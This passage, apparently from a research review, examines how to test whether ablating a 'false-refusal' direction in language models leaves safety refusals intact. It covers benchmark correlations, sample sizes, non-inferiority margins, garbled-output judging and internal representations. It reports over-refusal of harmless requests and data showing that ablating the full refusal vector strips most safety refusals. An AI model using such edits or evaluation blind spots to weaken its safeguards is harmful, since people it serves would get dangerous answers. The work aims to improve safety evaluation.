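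Models that scored well on HarmBench also tended to score well on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89). Scores on both were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where a high score means answering pseudo-harmful requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests thus tend to refuse more safe ones too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the three benchmarks as measures of a single trait, refusal strictness, with a higher OR-Bench-Hard score indicating less of it.

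Ablation is supposed to break that pattern by raising the score on OR-Bench-Hard without lowering the one on HarmBench. The correlation describes differences between models, so it can't show what an edit does to one of them. But it is a reason to expect the two kinds of refusal to fall together, and to ask for good evidence for any report that they did not.

One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The other two factors were truthfulness and what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm, which links AdvBench to a set of health questions. They scored only these two of the eight benchmarks by matching text, so the link may partly reflect the shared scoring method. The number of factors is uncertain, since some of the statistical criteria favoured two.

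The overlap is so large that 75 well-chosen questions, under 2% of the total, were enough to estimate the models' scores on all three factors. For refusal strictness, a chosen set of 25 ranked the models almost the same way as the full benchmarks (a correlation of 0.94), and a random set of 25 did nearly as well (0.90). Most questions of one kind can nearly substitute for one another. Adding several hundred more AdvBench-style requests would make the estimate for that kind of request more precise but add little information about other kinds.

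Stewart and colleagues found the opposite problem in HarmBench, whose single score combines different abilities. They fitted statistical models with one or more underlying abilities to most of the data and checked how well each model predicted the rest. A model with separate abilities for direct, scenario-based and copyright requests predicted the held-out responses clearly better than any model with a single ability. Direct and scenario-based requests still differed somewhat when the researchers removed the copyright requests. Ablation could therefore weaken refusals of scenario-based requests while hardly changing the overall HarmBench score, so ablation studies should report results for each type separately.

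### Combining both sides in one index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The index scores models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same types of harm. It combines four public evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench, with the company's own evaluation, which applies common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The company runs downloadable models without external safety filters, so an edited model's score would reflect the model itself.

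Weighting refusals more heavily helps avoid rewarding a model that answers everything, but a single score still isn't enough to judge an edit. Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, scored by phrase matching, illustrate this. The last column below is a weighted mean, chosen for this example, with two thirds of the weight on refusals.

| Vector ablated | Harmful requests refused | Pseudo-harmful requests answered | Weighted mean |
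|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 14.8% | 70.1 |
| False-refusal vector, orthogonalized | 96.9% | 65.6% | 86.5 |
| False-refusal vector, raw | 53.9% | 100% | 69.3 |
| Refusal vector | 7.0% | 100% | 38.0 |

The mean correctly ranks the orthogonalized edit first and the model that lost nearly all its refusals last. But the original model scores almost the same as one that answers nearly half of all harmful requests. With these weights, a gain of ten points on safe requests cancels a loss of five points on harmful ones. Someone choosing between products may accept that tradeoff, but the mean can't support a claim that safety refusals stayed intact, because that claim concerns only the refusal column.

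### Requests whose harmfulness is disputed

Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response depends on judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. Scale Labs' *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which closed in January 2025, limited its 1,000 human-written prompts in a similar way because definitions of harm are likely to differ between companies and platforms.

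Excluding requests that people disagree about makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the requests that ablation is most likely to affect, since a model's refusals tend to be least firm on those requests. As a result, the test may mostly cover refusals that ablation is least likely to damage.

Whether a refusal is labeled correct or false depends on whose policy is used, and policies change. OpenAI's earlier rules required its models to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The newer rules that Yuan and colleagues describe allow a model to give a broad overview of common methods used by car thieves, but not practical guidance. An edit that made a model give such an overview would count as a safety failure under the old policy and as a corrected false refusal under the new one.

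Yuan and colleagues sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious and report each group separately. They acknowledge that some prompts labelled malicious are arguably dual-use, but a similar division would still improve tests of ablation. Without it, a model that begins to describe car theft in general terms and a model that begins to write working malware could show the same rise in compliance. It isn't obvious whether a model should comply with dual-use prompts more or less often, so researchers would need to grade what the model wrote in response to them, preferably against more than one policy.

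## How many requests it takes to show that nothing changed

Even with well-chosen requests and a reliable judge, a small test can miss a real loss of safety refusals by chance. Wang and colleagues tested each model on 228 harmful requests, and no model answered more than about seven additional requests after the edit. This result is reassuring only if 228 requests would probably have been enough to reveal a loss large enough to matter.

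### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. A non-significant result can mean that nothing changed, or that the study was too small to detect the change. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference its researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with cure rates 20 percentage points apart.

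A confidence interval shows how much a result leaves open. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. For two independent samples of n requests, with compliance rates p₁ before the edit and p₂ after it, the usual approximate interval is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Applied to the main results for Llama-2-7B, it gives:

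| Test set | Answered before | Answered after | Rise in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 3 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 2.0 | −3.4 to +7.4 |
| Other harmful requests | 2 of 128 | 7 of 128 | 3.9 | −0.6 to +8.4 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows that the edit made the model answer more harmful requests. But both also include a rise of seven points, which would more than triple the model's original rate, so the data can't reliably distinguish a harmless edit from one that did substantial harm.

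Even if the edited model had answered three of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, the same number as the original model, the interval for the change would have run from −4.7 to +4.7 points. That result would have left open a rise of more than four points.

### The non-inferiority test

Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. Their solution is the non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researchers assume that the deterioration is at least as large as a chosen margin, M, and try to disprove it. For an edited model, the test has three steps:

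1. Before testing, choose M, the largest acceptable rise in harmful compliance.
2. Measure the rise and calculate its 95% confidence interval.
3. Conclude that the edit is non-inferior only if the upper end of the interval is below M.

A small study now tends to fail because its interval is wide. Llama-2-7B fails on both test sets with a margin of two or five points, and would pass only with a margin of about nine points.

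The result depends heavily on M, so regulators restrict how researchers may choose it. The European Medicines Agency applies the test to side effects as well as to effectiveness. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires researchers to fix the margin in advance and, for safety, to base it on an acceptable increase in risk. If no feasible trial could meet a defensible margin, researchers should say so rather than choose a margin they can meet. They also may not widen the margin because they expect the treatment to have other advantages.

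That last rule matters for ablation, which is done to gain an advantage elsewhere. A developer following EMA would set the margin according to the harm that extra answers could do and weigh the benefits separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a little more permissive. Under its *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a wider margin may be justified if the drug has been shown to have an important advantage, though the guidance covers effectiveness and not safety.

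Passing shows that any loss of refusals is smaller than the developer's limit, not that nothing changed. Suppose a model answers 3% of 10,000 harmful requests before an edit and 4% of another 10,000 after it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, so the edit passes with a two-point limit even though it has measurably weakened the model's refusals.

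Poor measurement is also more dangerous here than in an ordinary comparison, because it tends to hide differences, which makes a significant difference harder to find but non-inferiority easier to claim. Blatant requests that every model refuses have this effect, as do judges that miss harmful answers. A positive control, meaning a model with a known loss of refusals, helps to show that a test can detect damage. Wang and colleagues have one in the model with the raw false-refusal vector ablated, but its harmful compliance rose by 44 points. Requests that reveal a rise that large might not reveal a rise of two points.

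### How many requests are enough

Power is the chance that a study reaches its goal. In a non-inferiority test it is the chance of passing when the edit truly changes nothing, and researchers often aim for 80%. If the model answers a share p of harmful requests both before and after the edit, the number of requests needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 3% and M = 2 points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0582 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests before the edit and another 1,140 after it. Each set is about eleven times the size of JailbreakBench.

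The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number. A one-point margin requires about 4,570 requests per condition, and a five-point margin about 180. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can run these calculations and account for some requests being hard for both models.

### Comparing the same requests before and after

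These figures assume that the two versions of the model receive unrelated requests. In practice, researchers give both versions the same requests, which removes much of the noise. A request that both versions refuse adds nothing to the difference between them. Miller (2024) calls this gain in precision "free" in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, because it comes from analysing the same data request by request.

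McNemar's table sorts the requests by what happened to each. The published totals for JailbreakBench are compatible with this version:

| | Refused after | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused before** | 95 | 2 |
| **Answered before** | 0 | 3 |

Only the requests whose label flipped matter for the change. Let b be the number that went from refused to answered, here 2, and c the number that went the other way, here 0. The rise is (b − c)/n, and its standard error, which measures its typical chance error, is

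√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

This gives a rise of 2 points with a 95% interval of −0.7 to +4.7, clearly narrower than before. But the same totals could come from five requests switching from refused to answered and three switching the other way. The interval would then be −3.5 to +7.5, and pairing would not have narrowed it. Wang and colleagues report only totals, so a reader can't tell which interval is right.

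With so few flips, even the narrower interval understates the uncertainty. The Tango interval, which is designed for paired data with small counts, gives about −2 to +7 points for the first version of the table. Two flips aren't strong evidence, even though pairing makes each request more informative.

McNemar's exact test checks whether flips go in one direction more often than chance would produce. For the first table, the chance of two flips going the same way is 0.5. For the set of 128, where the model went from two answers to seven, the corresponding probability is 0.06 if five requests flipped towards answering and none flipped back, and up to 0.18 if some did flip back. None of these values is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

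For a paired study, the share of requests expected to flip replaces 2p(1 − p) in the sample-size formula. If equal numbers flip in each direction, ruling out a two-point rise takes about 785 requests when 4% flip and about 390 when 2% flip. Both are rough minimums, since the formula is least reliable when flips are rare.

Some requests switch between being refused and being answered even when nobody has edited the model. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. On 472 plain harmful requests to one model, rerunning the requests in a different order changed 9 labels. Running the model with fewer experts changed 28 labels but left the compliance rate the same, so 14 requests had gained a harmful answer and 14 had lost one, which the rate alone would not show.

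A single response per request can also hide changes. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose an edit raises the chance of a harmful answer to some request from 5% to 40%. Greedy decoding may well produce a refusal both before and after the edit, but users of a chatbot that samples its responses would notice the increase. Miller advises against changing a model's sampling settings just to reduce noise and recommends collecting several responses per request instead. In his example with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

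### A test that used a margin

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did a non-inferiority test of refusals much like the one needed for ablation. They had found that running fewer experts makes a model faster but weakens its refusals, so they proposed using all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response. To check this remedy, they set a margin of three points and fixed their analysis before generating responses to 889 new harmful requests, each with instructions telling the model not to refuse.

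| Model | Rise with fewer experts | Rise with the remedy | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | No |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed because the upper end of its interval was not below three points, although its measured rise was 2.6 points. Readers might ordinarily have taken that rise for a minor side effect. The researchers used a 90% interval, which is easier to pass than the 95% interval regulators prefer, so the failure is more informative.

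### When the model answers none of the requests

A model that answers none of the harmful requests in a test may still answer others. If its true compliance rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The edited Llama-2-7B answered none of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200, so the model might still answer up to 1.5% of similar prompts. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 requests with no harmful answers. The rule assumes that the tested requests resemble the ones that matter.

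### Why five models are not five times the evidence

Across all five of Wang and colleagues' models, the number of JailbreakBench requests answered rose from 19 to 25 out of 500, or from 3.8% to 5.0%. The interval for that change is −1.3 to +3.7 points, which would rule out a rise of four points, but only if the 500 trials before the edit and the 500 after can be treated as independent.

But there were only 100 different requests, each given to five models. A request whose wording gets past one edited model may well get past the others, particularly since three of the five belong to the Llama 2 family. If, for example, the changes on a given request have a correlation of 0.3 between models, the 500 pairs of responses carry about as much information as 500/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or 227, independent pairs.

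The same thing happens when a test contains several versions of one question. Miller found that allowing for such groups nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, and tripled it on a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) allows for them by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

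Even with correct standard errors, an average over five models doesn't show how ablation affects the one model someone deploys. On the 128 other harmful requests, average compliance rose by 1.0 point, but it rose by 3.8 points for Llama-2-7B and fell by 1.5 points for Llama-2-70B. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the effect of removing experts varied so much across nine models that no single figure described them all, and they concluded that each model needs its own test. Ablation also needs to be tested on each model separately.

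Combining different requests for one model is more defensible. Llama-2-7B answered about 5 of the 228 harmful requests before the edit and 12 after it, a rise of 3.1 percentage points with an interval of −0.4 to +6.5. This calculation assumes that the two sets of requests don't overlap and that the conditions are independent. It is probably the best single summary of the evidence on harmful requests for that model, but it is still consistent with a rise of six points.

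### One damaged category can disappear in the total

An overall rate can also hide a serious loss of refusals for one type of harm. Of the roughly 400 requests in HarmBench, 56 concern chemical and biological harm. If an edit made a model answer another 10% of those and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise by only 1.4 points. The edit could pass a test with a two-point margin while damaging the refusals that matter most.

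Checking each category separately solves this but takes far more data. HarmBench has 25 requests about harassment, and by the rule of three, even if a model refuses all of them, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 12%. Under the earlier assumptions, ruling out a two-point rise in each of seven categories takes 1,140 independent requests per category, or about 8,000 per condition. Even then, an edit that changed nothing would have only a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of passing in all seven.

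Testing many categories for damage creates the opposite problem, false alarms. With seven tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. Researchers therefore tighten the threshold, which makes real damage harder to detect. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) gave five models the same 300 requests in a baseline form and six altered forms, and corrected for all 30 comparisons. In one altered form, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rose from 0.67% (two answers) to 2.33% (seven), which was not significant. With that correction, the smallest rise that could have been significant was 11 requests, or 3.7 points, and only if no requests flipped the other way.

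A practical compromise is to set a strict margin in advance for each of the few categories where extra answers would do the most damage, and to collect enough requests to test it. The remaining categories can share a looser overall margin.

### Choosing λ on the test data

Researchers can also underestimate harmful compliance if they try several values of the orthogonalization coefficient λ and report the one with the lowest measured rate, because they partly select for luck. Suppose five values all have a true compliance rate of 5%, and researchers test each on 128 requests. If the chance errors are independent, the lowest of the five measured rates will average about 3%. Using the same requests for every value makes the errors partly shared, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

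Wang and colleagues recommend a λ of about 0.8 for three of their models, based on curves that include harmful compliance. Those curves therefore can't also serve as an independent test of safety at 0.8. The choice doesn't affect their main results, which use full orthogonalization. A developer who adopts 0.8 should test it on harmful requests that weren't used to choose it.

A remedy can look safer on the prompts used to develop it than on new requests. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's harmful compliance rose by 0.6 points on the prompts that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used while developing their remedy, and by 2.6 points on the 889 new requests. Chance or a different mix of requests may explain the gap.

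### From percentages to harmful answers

Whether a margin of two percentage points is tolerable depends on how many harmful requests a model receives. The table is for an edit that raises harmful compliance from 3% to 5%, assuming that users' harmful requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test.

| Harmful share of all requests | Harmful requests per million | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Increase |
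|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |

If 1% of requests are harmful, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would give 20,000 more harmful answers daily after a 2-point drop in its refusal rate for harmful requests. At 7.4 points, the upper end of Llama-2-7B's interval on JailbreakBench, it would give 74,000 more.

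The edit can add more useful answers than harmful ones. If 2% of requests are pseudo-harmful and the edit raises the share of them that the model answers by 30 percentage points, users gain 6,000 useful answers per million requests, or 30 for each additional harmful answer. Whether the edit is worthwhile also depends on how severe the harm is, since one dangerous answer could outweigh all 6,000 useful ones.

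The table also treats each request as a separate event, but someone intent on getting a harmful answer can rephrase and try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 26% at a compliance rate of 3% and 40% at 5%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, but a small rise in compliance per request can still greatly increase the chance that a persistent user eventually gets a harmful answer.

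## Checks that general ability is unchanged

Removing a direction from every activation could damage a model's general ability, because the model may also use that direction to answer ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues ran three standard tests of general ability on each model before and after the edit, and the scores barely changed. These scores also affect how much we can trust the harmful-request results, since a model might fail to give harmful answers only because it can no longer write coherently.

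### What the three tests measure

MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to college physics, and mostly tests knowledge. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 school science questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong, so it requires somewhat more reasoning. In both tests, the software counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and the model writes no text. A fall in either score could mean that an edit had damaged stored facts or the ability to understand a question.

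WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model reads each article and, at every word, gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If p is that probability, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity could reveal broad damage to grammar and vocabulary. But because the model predicts each word from the real text rather than from its own output, perplexity may not reveal faults that build up as the model writes, such as repeating a phrase over and over.

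### Results for the five models

| Model | MMLU, % correct | ARC-Challenge, % correct | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 52.9 → 52.1 | 47.9 → 47.6 | 38.4 → 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.9 → 66.7 | 53.9 → 52.8 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.6 → 47.2 | 44.9 → 44.8 | 11.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.6 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 46.4 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 63.8 → 63.4 | 53.7 → 53.5 | 6.9 → 6.9 |

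Wang and colleagues write that every change is smaller than 1.0 points, but Llama-3-8B lost 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge, or about 13 questions. Their misstatement is minor, and the loss could be due to chance. If 5% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.2.

All ten accuracy scores fell, though, by an average of 0.42 points on each test. All ten would be very unlikely to fall if the edit had no effect and the scores were independent. The scores aren't fully independent, because all five models answered the same questions, but the edit probably does lower accuracy very slightly.

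In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues also ran the unedited models with Llama 2's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that urges caution. MMLU scores changed by at most 1.3 points, but four of the five models lost between 5.6 and 8.4 points on ARC-Challenge. The changes after ablation are small by comparison, which suggests that ARC-Challenge scores would have changed more if ablation had disturbed the models more.

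A flat score is also weaker evidence of unchanged ability when the test has fewer questions. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025), which addresses false refusals by a different method, lists all 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions but only 285 for MMLU. With 285 questions, three more wrong answers lower the score by 1.1 points.

### The filter on first-token probabilities

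Small changes on these tests are partly built into the method. Before choosing a vector, Wang and colleagues discarded every candidate whose ablation shifted the probabilities of the response's first token by more than 0.2. They measured the shift as KL divergence, which compares each possible token's probability before the edit, p, with its probability afterwards, q:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q)

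The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose a model starts its answer to a question about yoga with "Yoga" 70% of the time, "Here" 20% and "Sure" 10%, and an edit changes these to 50%, 30% and 20%. Then

KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

and the vector passes. If the edit changed them to 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence would be 0.201 and the vector would just fail.

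Arditi and colleagues had used a stricter limit of 0.1 on the average divergence over 32 harmless requests. An average can stay low even when a few requests are badly affected. Suppose an edit did not affect 30 of the 32 requests but, on the other two, cut the probability of a nearly certain first token to 5%. Each of those two would have a divergence of about 3, but the average would be 0.19, still below the looser limit of 0.2.

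Filtering is sensible, and a developer who adopted the method would do it too. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later kept the same limit of 0.2. But because of the filter, the benchmark scores are good evidence about vectors that pass it and little evidence about false-refusal vectors in general. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a vector chosen because it barely changes first tokens was likely to barely change MMLU scores. Wang and colleagues themselves credit the filter for MMLU scores staying flat when they varied λ.

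### Adding the refusal vector back

If ablation weakens safety refusals, one possible repair is to strengthen refusal again by steering. Wang and colleagues tried this by ablating the false-refusal vector and also adding a multiple α of the refusal vector r to the activations at one layer:

x′ = x + αr

In tests of many combinations of α and λ on Llama-2-7B, the model answered few JailbreakBench requests compared with the original when α was at least 0.2 and λ was at least 0.6. At these settings it also refused more pseudo-harmful requests, which defeats the purpose of the edit, and its MMLU, ARC-Challenge and perplexity scores got worse.

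Addition does more damage than ablation, probably because it moves every activation by the same amount, including those for a physics question. Ablation hardly changes an activation that has only a small component along the chosen direction. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted. The effect was strongest in Llama and weakest in Gemma.

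Scores improved on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. With α and λ both at 0.8, Llama-2-7B rose from 45.3 to 64.6 and Gemma-7B from 56.5 to 90.0. When Wang and colleagues read the responses, they found that these had become more cautious and were more often refusals, so the higher scores don't show that the edit made the models far more truthful.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) rewards caution because it counts an answer as truthful if it states nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful, so the benchmark scores informativeness separately. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

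The problem is acute for Llama-2-7B. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the unedited model refused about 36% of TruthfulQA questions. Their judge models rated 93.7% of its answers truthful and 63.0% informative. One steering method raised the truthful share to 95.7% but lowered the informative share to 54.9%, so the apparent gain in truthfulness came with less useful answers.

The same bias can count against an edit that successfully removes false refusals. A model that stops refusing gives more answers that could be false, so its TruthfulQA score may fall even if the edit removed no knowledge. Arditi and colleagues saw TruthfulQA scores fall after removing refusals. One solution is to exclude refusals before scoring, as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) did. Researchers comparing a model before and after an edit should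 then score only the questions that both versions answered, so that the two scores cover the same questions.

Refusals can also look like lost ability when a test requires written answers. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that a model failed every maths problem under a rival steering method, and attributes this to the method treating the problems as malicious prompts and making the model refuse them. The score of zero therefore didn't measure the model's ability to do maths.

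### Why flat ability scores don't show that safety is intact

MMLU, ARC-Challenge and WikiText contain no requests for harmful help, and the model doesn't write a response to any of them. They therefore can't elicit a refusal, and a model could stop refusing harmful requests entirely without scoring worse on them.

When Wang and colleagues lowered λ, the models answered more harmful requests while their MMLU accuracy stayed flat. Arditi and colleagues likewise found that most models kept nearly all their knowledge and reasoning scores after they stopped refusing altogether. The mechanism behind refusal seems largely separate from the one behind answering exam questions. This makes it easier to edit refusals without reducing general ability, but it also means that ability scores can't replace tests on harmful requests.

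### How damaged ability can look like safety

The ability checks still matter for safety, because an edit that damages a model's writing can hide a loss of refusals. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a set of requests. After an edit, it answers 20% of them, but half of all its answers are nonsense. If the judge treats nonsense as harmless, measured harmful compliance is still 10%, so the edit appears to have preserved safety.

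Other judges make the opposite mistake and label garbled text as harmful. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) examined an edited model that responded to half of 240 harmful requests with garbled, repetitive text. HarmBench's classifier labelled 1.7% of these 120 garbled responses harmful, while Llama Guard, another widely used judge, labelled 98.3% harmful. The two agreed on the fluent responses. Counting garbled responses as harmless lowered the overall rate of harmful answers measured by Llama Guard from 64.8% to 15.8%.

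Matching responses against a list of refusal phrases also counts garbled text as compliance, so a nonsensical reply to a safe request is scored as a useful answer. Wang and colleagues' main results use such a list for safe requests and WildGuard for harmful ones. If WildGuard classifies nonsense as harmless, garbled responses would improve both sets of figures, and the model would appear to make fewer false refusals without becoming less safe.

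Garbled output probably doesn't explain their results, since perplexity hardly changed and their sample responses are fluent. The flat MMLU scores are less reassuring than they look, because in Dang and Ngo's experiments MMLU moved by at most 0.7 points even for the model that produced nonsense half the time. But that edit affected only the last layer, after the model had done most of its processing. MMLU may be more sensitive to edits at every layer, and it can certainly detect heavy damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one way of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, a sharper decline than on two tests of written answers.

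### Checks that would close the gap

Papers still commonly rely on multiple-choice tests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses MMLU accuracy to measure usefulness, and *MetaSteer* (2026) uses MMLU and TruthfulQA to check that steering preserves ability. Four additions to these tests would make a claim that ability is unchanged much stronger.

**Long answers.** A small fault matters more the longer the model writes. If an edit gave each token a 0.1% chance of making the answer go wrong, a one-letter MMLU answer would almost never go wrong, but a 500-token answer would 39% of the time. Researchers can test long answers with MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades 80 multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, or AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's. They need to measure whether the answers got worse, not just whether they changed. Dang and Ngo found that edits that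 left MMLU scores almost unchanged had substantially rewritten up to 88% of a model's answers to ordinary requests, but most of the new answers were no worse.

**Instruction following.** IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a required number of sections. A program, not a judge model, checks whether each response meets them, so a fluent response that misses a constraint fails. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports accuracy on such prompts alongside a coherence score, which shows whether a model meets the constraints at the expense of coherence. Differences of less than a point need caution, because rewording the prompts alone lowered an unsteered model's average score from 78.3 to 77.5 in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026).

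Coding tasks could reveal slight damage to the model that a reader of its essays would overlook, because one wrong character can be enough to make a program fail its tests.

Researchers should report the **share of garbled responses** separately for harmful and safe requests. Dang and Ngo call a response garbled if it is at least 200 bytes long and a standard compression program shrinks it to under a fifth of its length. This rule catches repetitive text, which compresses well, but misses nonsense that doesn't repeat. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any output with recognisable words but no coherent meaning. A judge model or a person has to apply that definition.

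Several recent studies of steering include this check in their main measure. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) counts a change between refusal and compliance, in either direction, only if the new response isn't garbled. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) counts an answer as harmful only if it is both unsafe and coherent, and compares the result with a second judge's. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the shares of responses that are harmful, coherent, and both, so a reader can tell whether a low rate of harm comes from weak steering or incoherent text.

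A fuller breakdown of responses is even more informative. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) sorts a steered model's responses to harmful prompts into explicit refusals (91.2%), changes of topic (4.6%), incoherent or cut-off text (2.8%) and harmless compliance (1.4%). The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also labels gibberish that contains harmful elements, which a simple coherence filter would discard.

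Researchers can set a limit on garbling in advance, as they can for harmful compliance. *TRACE* (2026) increases its steering strength only if no more than 20 of 200 originally safe responses drop below its standards for text quality. Such a check would add very little work to an experiment like Wang and colleagues'. The 228 responses to harmful requests that each edited model has already written would be enough to show whether garbled text was hiding a loss of refusals.

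## Evidence from inside the model on whether the two kinds of refusal can be separated

Wang and colleagues tested each model on 228 harmful requests. Studies of a model's internals can help predict how it would respond to others. If false refusals and safety refusals depend on different parts of the model, removing one kind should leave the other intact on new requests too. If they depend mostly on the same parts, a good result on 228 requests is more likely to be due to luck or an easy test. Researchers have found evidence for both possibilities, partly because they compare different directions that have similar names.

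### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for separability. Chat software wraps each request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. The model has processed the whole request by either position, so both can carry information about all of it. But refusal depends partly on the template. Without the template's closing tokens, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on the harmful requests in AdvBench fell from 96% to 58.9%, and Llama-2-7B's from 100% to 85.3%.

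To find out what each position represents, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

s = cos(x, average of refused harmful) − cos(x, average of answered harmless)

Here x is the request's activation and cos stands for the cosine. The informative requests are the model's mistakes, because harmfulness and refusal then predict opposite scores. A falsely refused request should score below zero if the position represents harmfulness, and above zero if it represents refusal. In all three models tested, the average scores followed this pattern, although in Llama-2-7B the refusal pattern emerged only in the later layers:

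| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |

Resemblance doesn't show that the model uses either signal, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They built a harmfulness vector at the end of the request and a refusal vector at the end of the template. Adding the harmfulness vector made Llama-3-8B refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal vector made it refuse up to 100%. To tell the two vectors apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not, so that recognising harm would lead to an agreeable reply.

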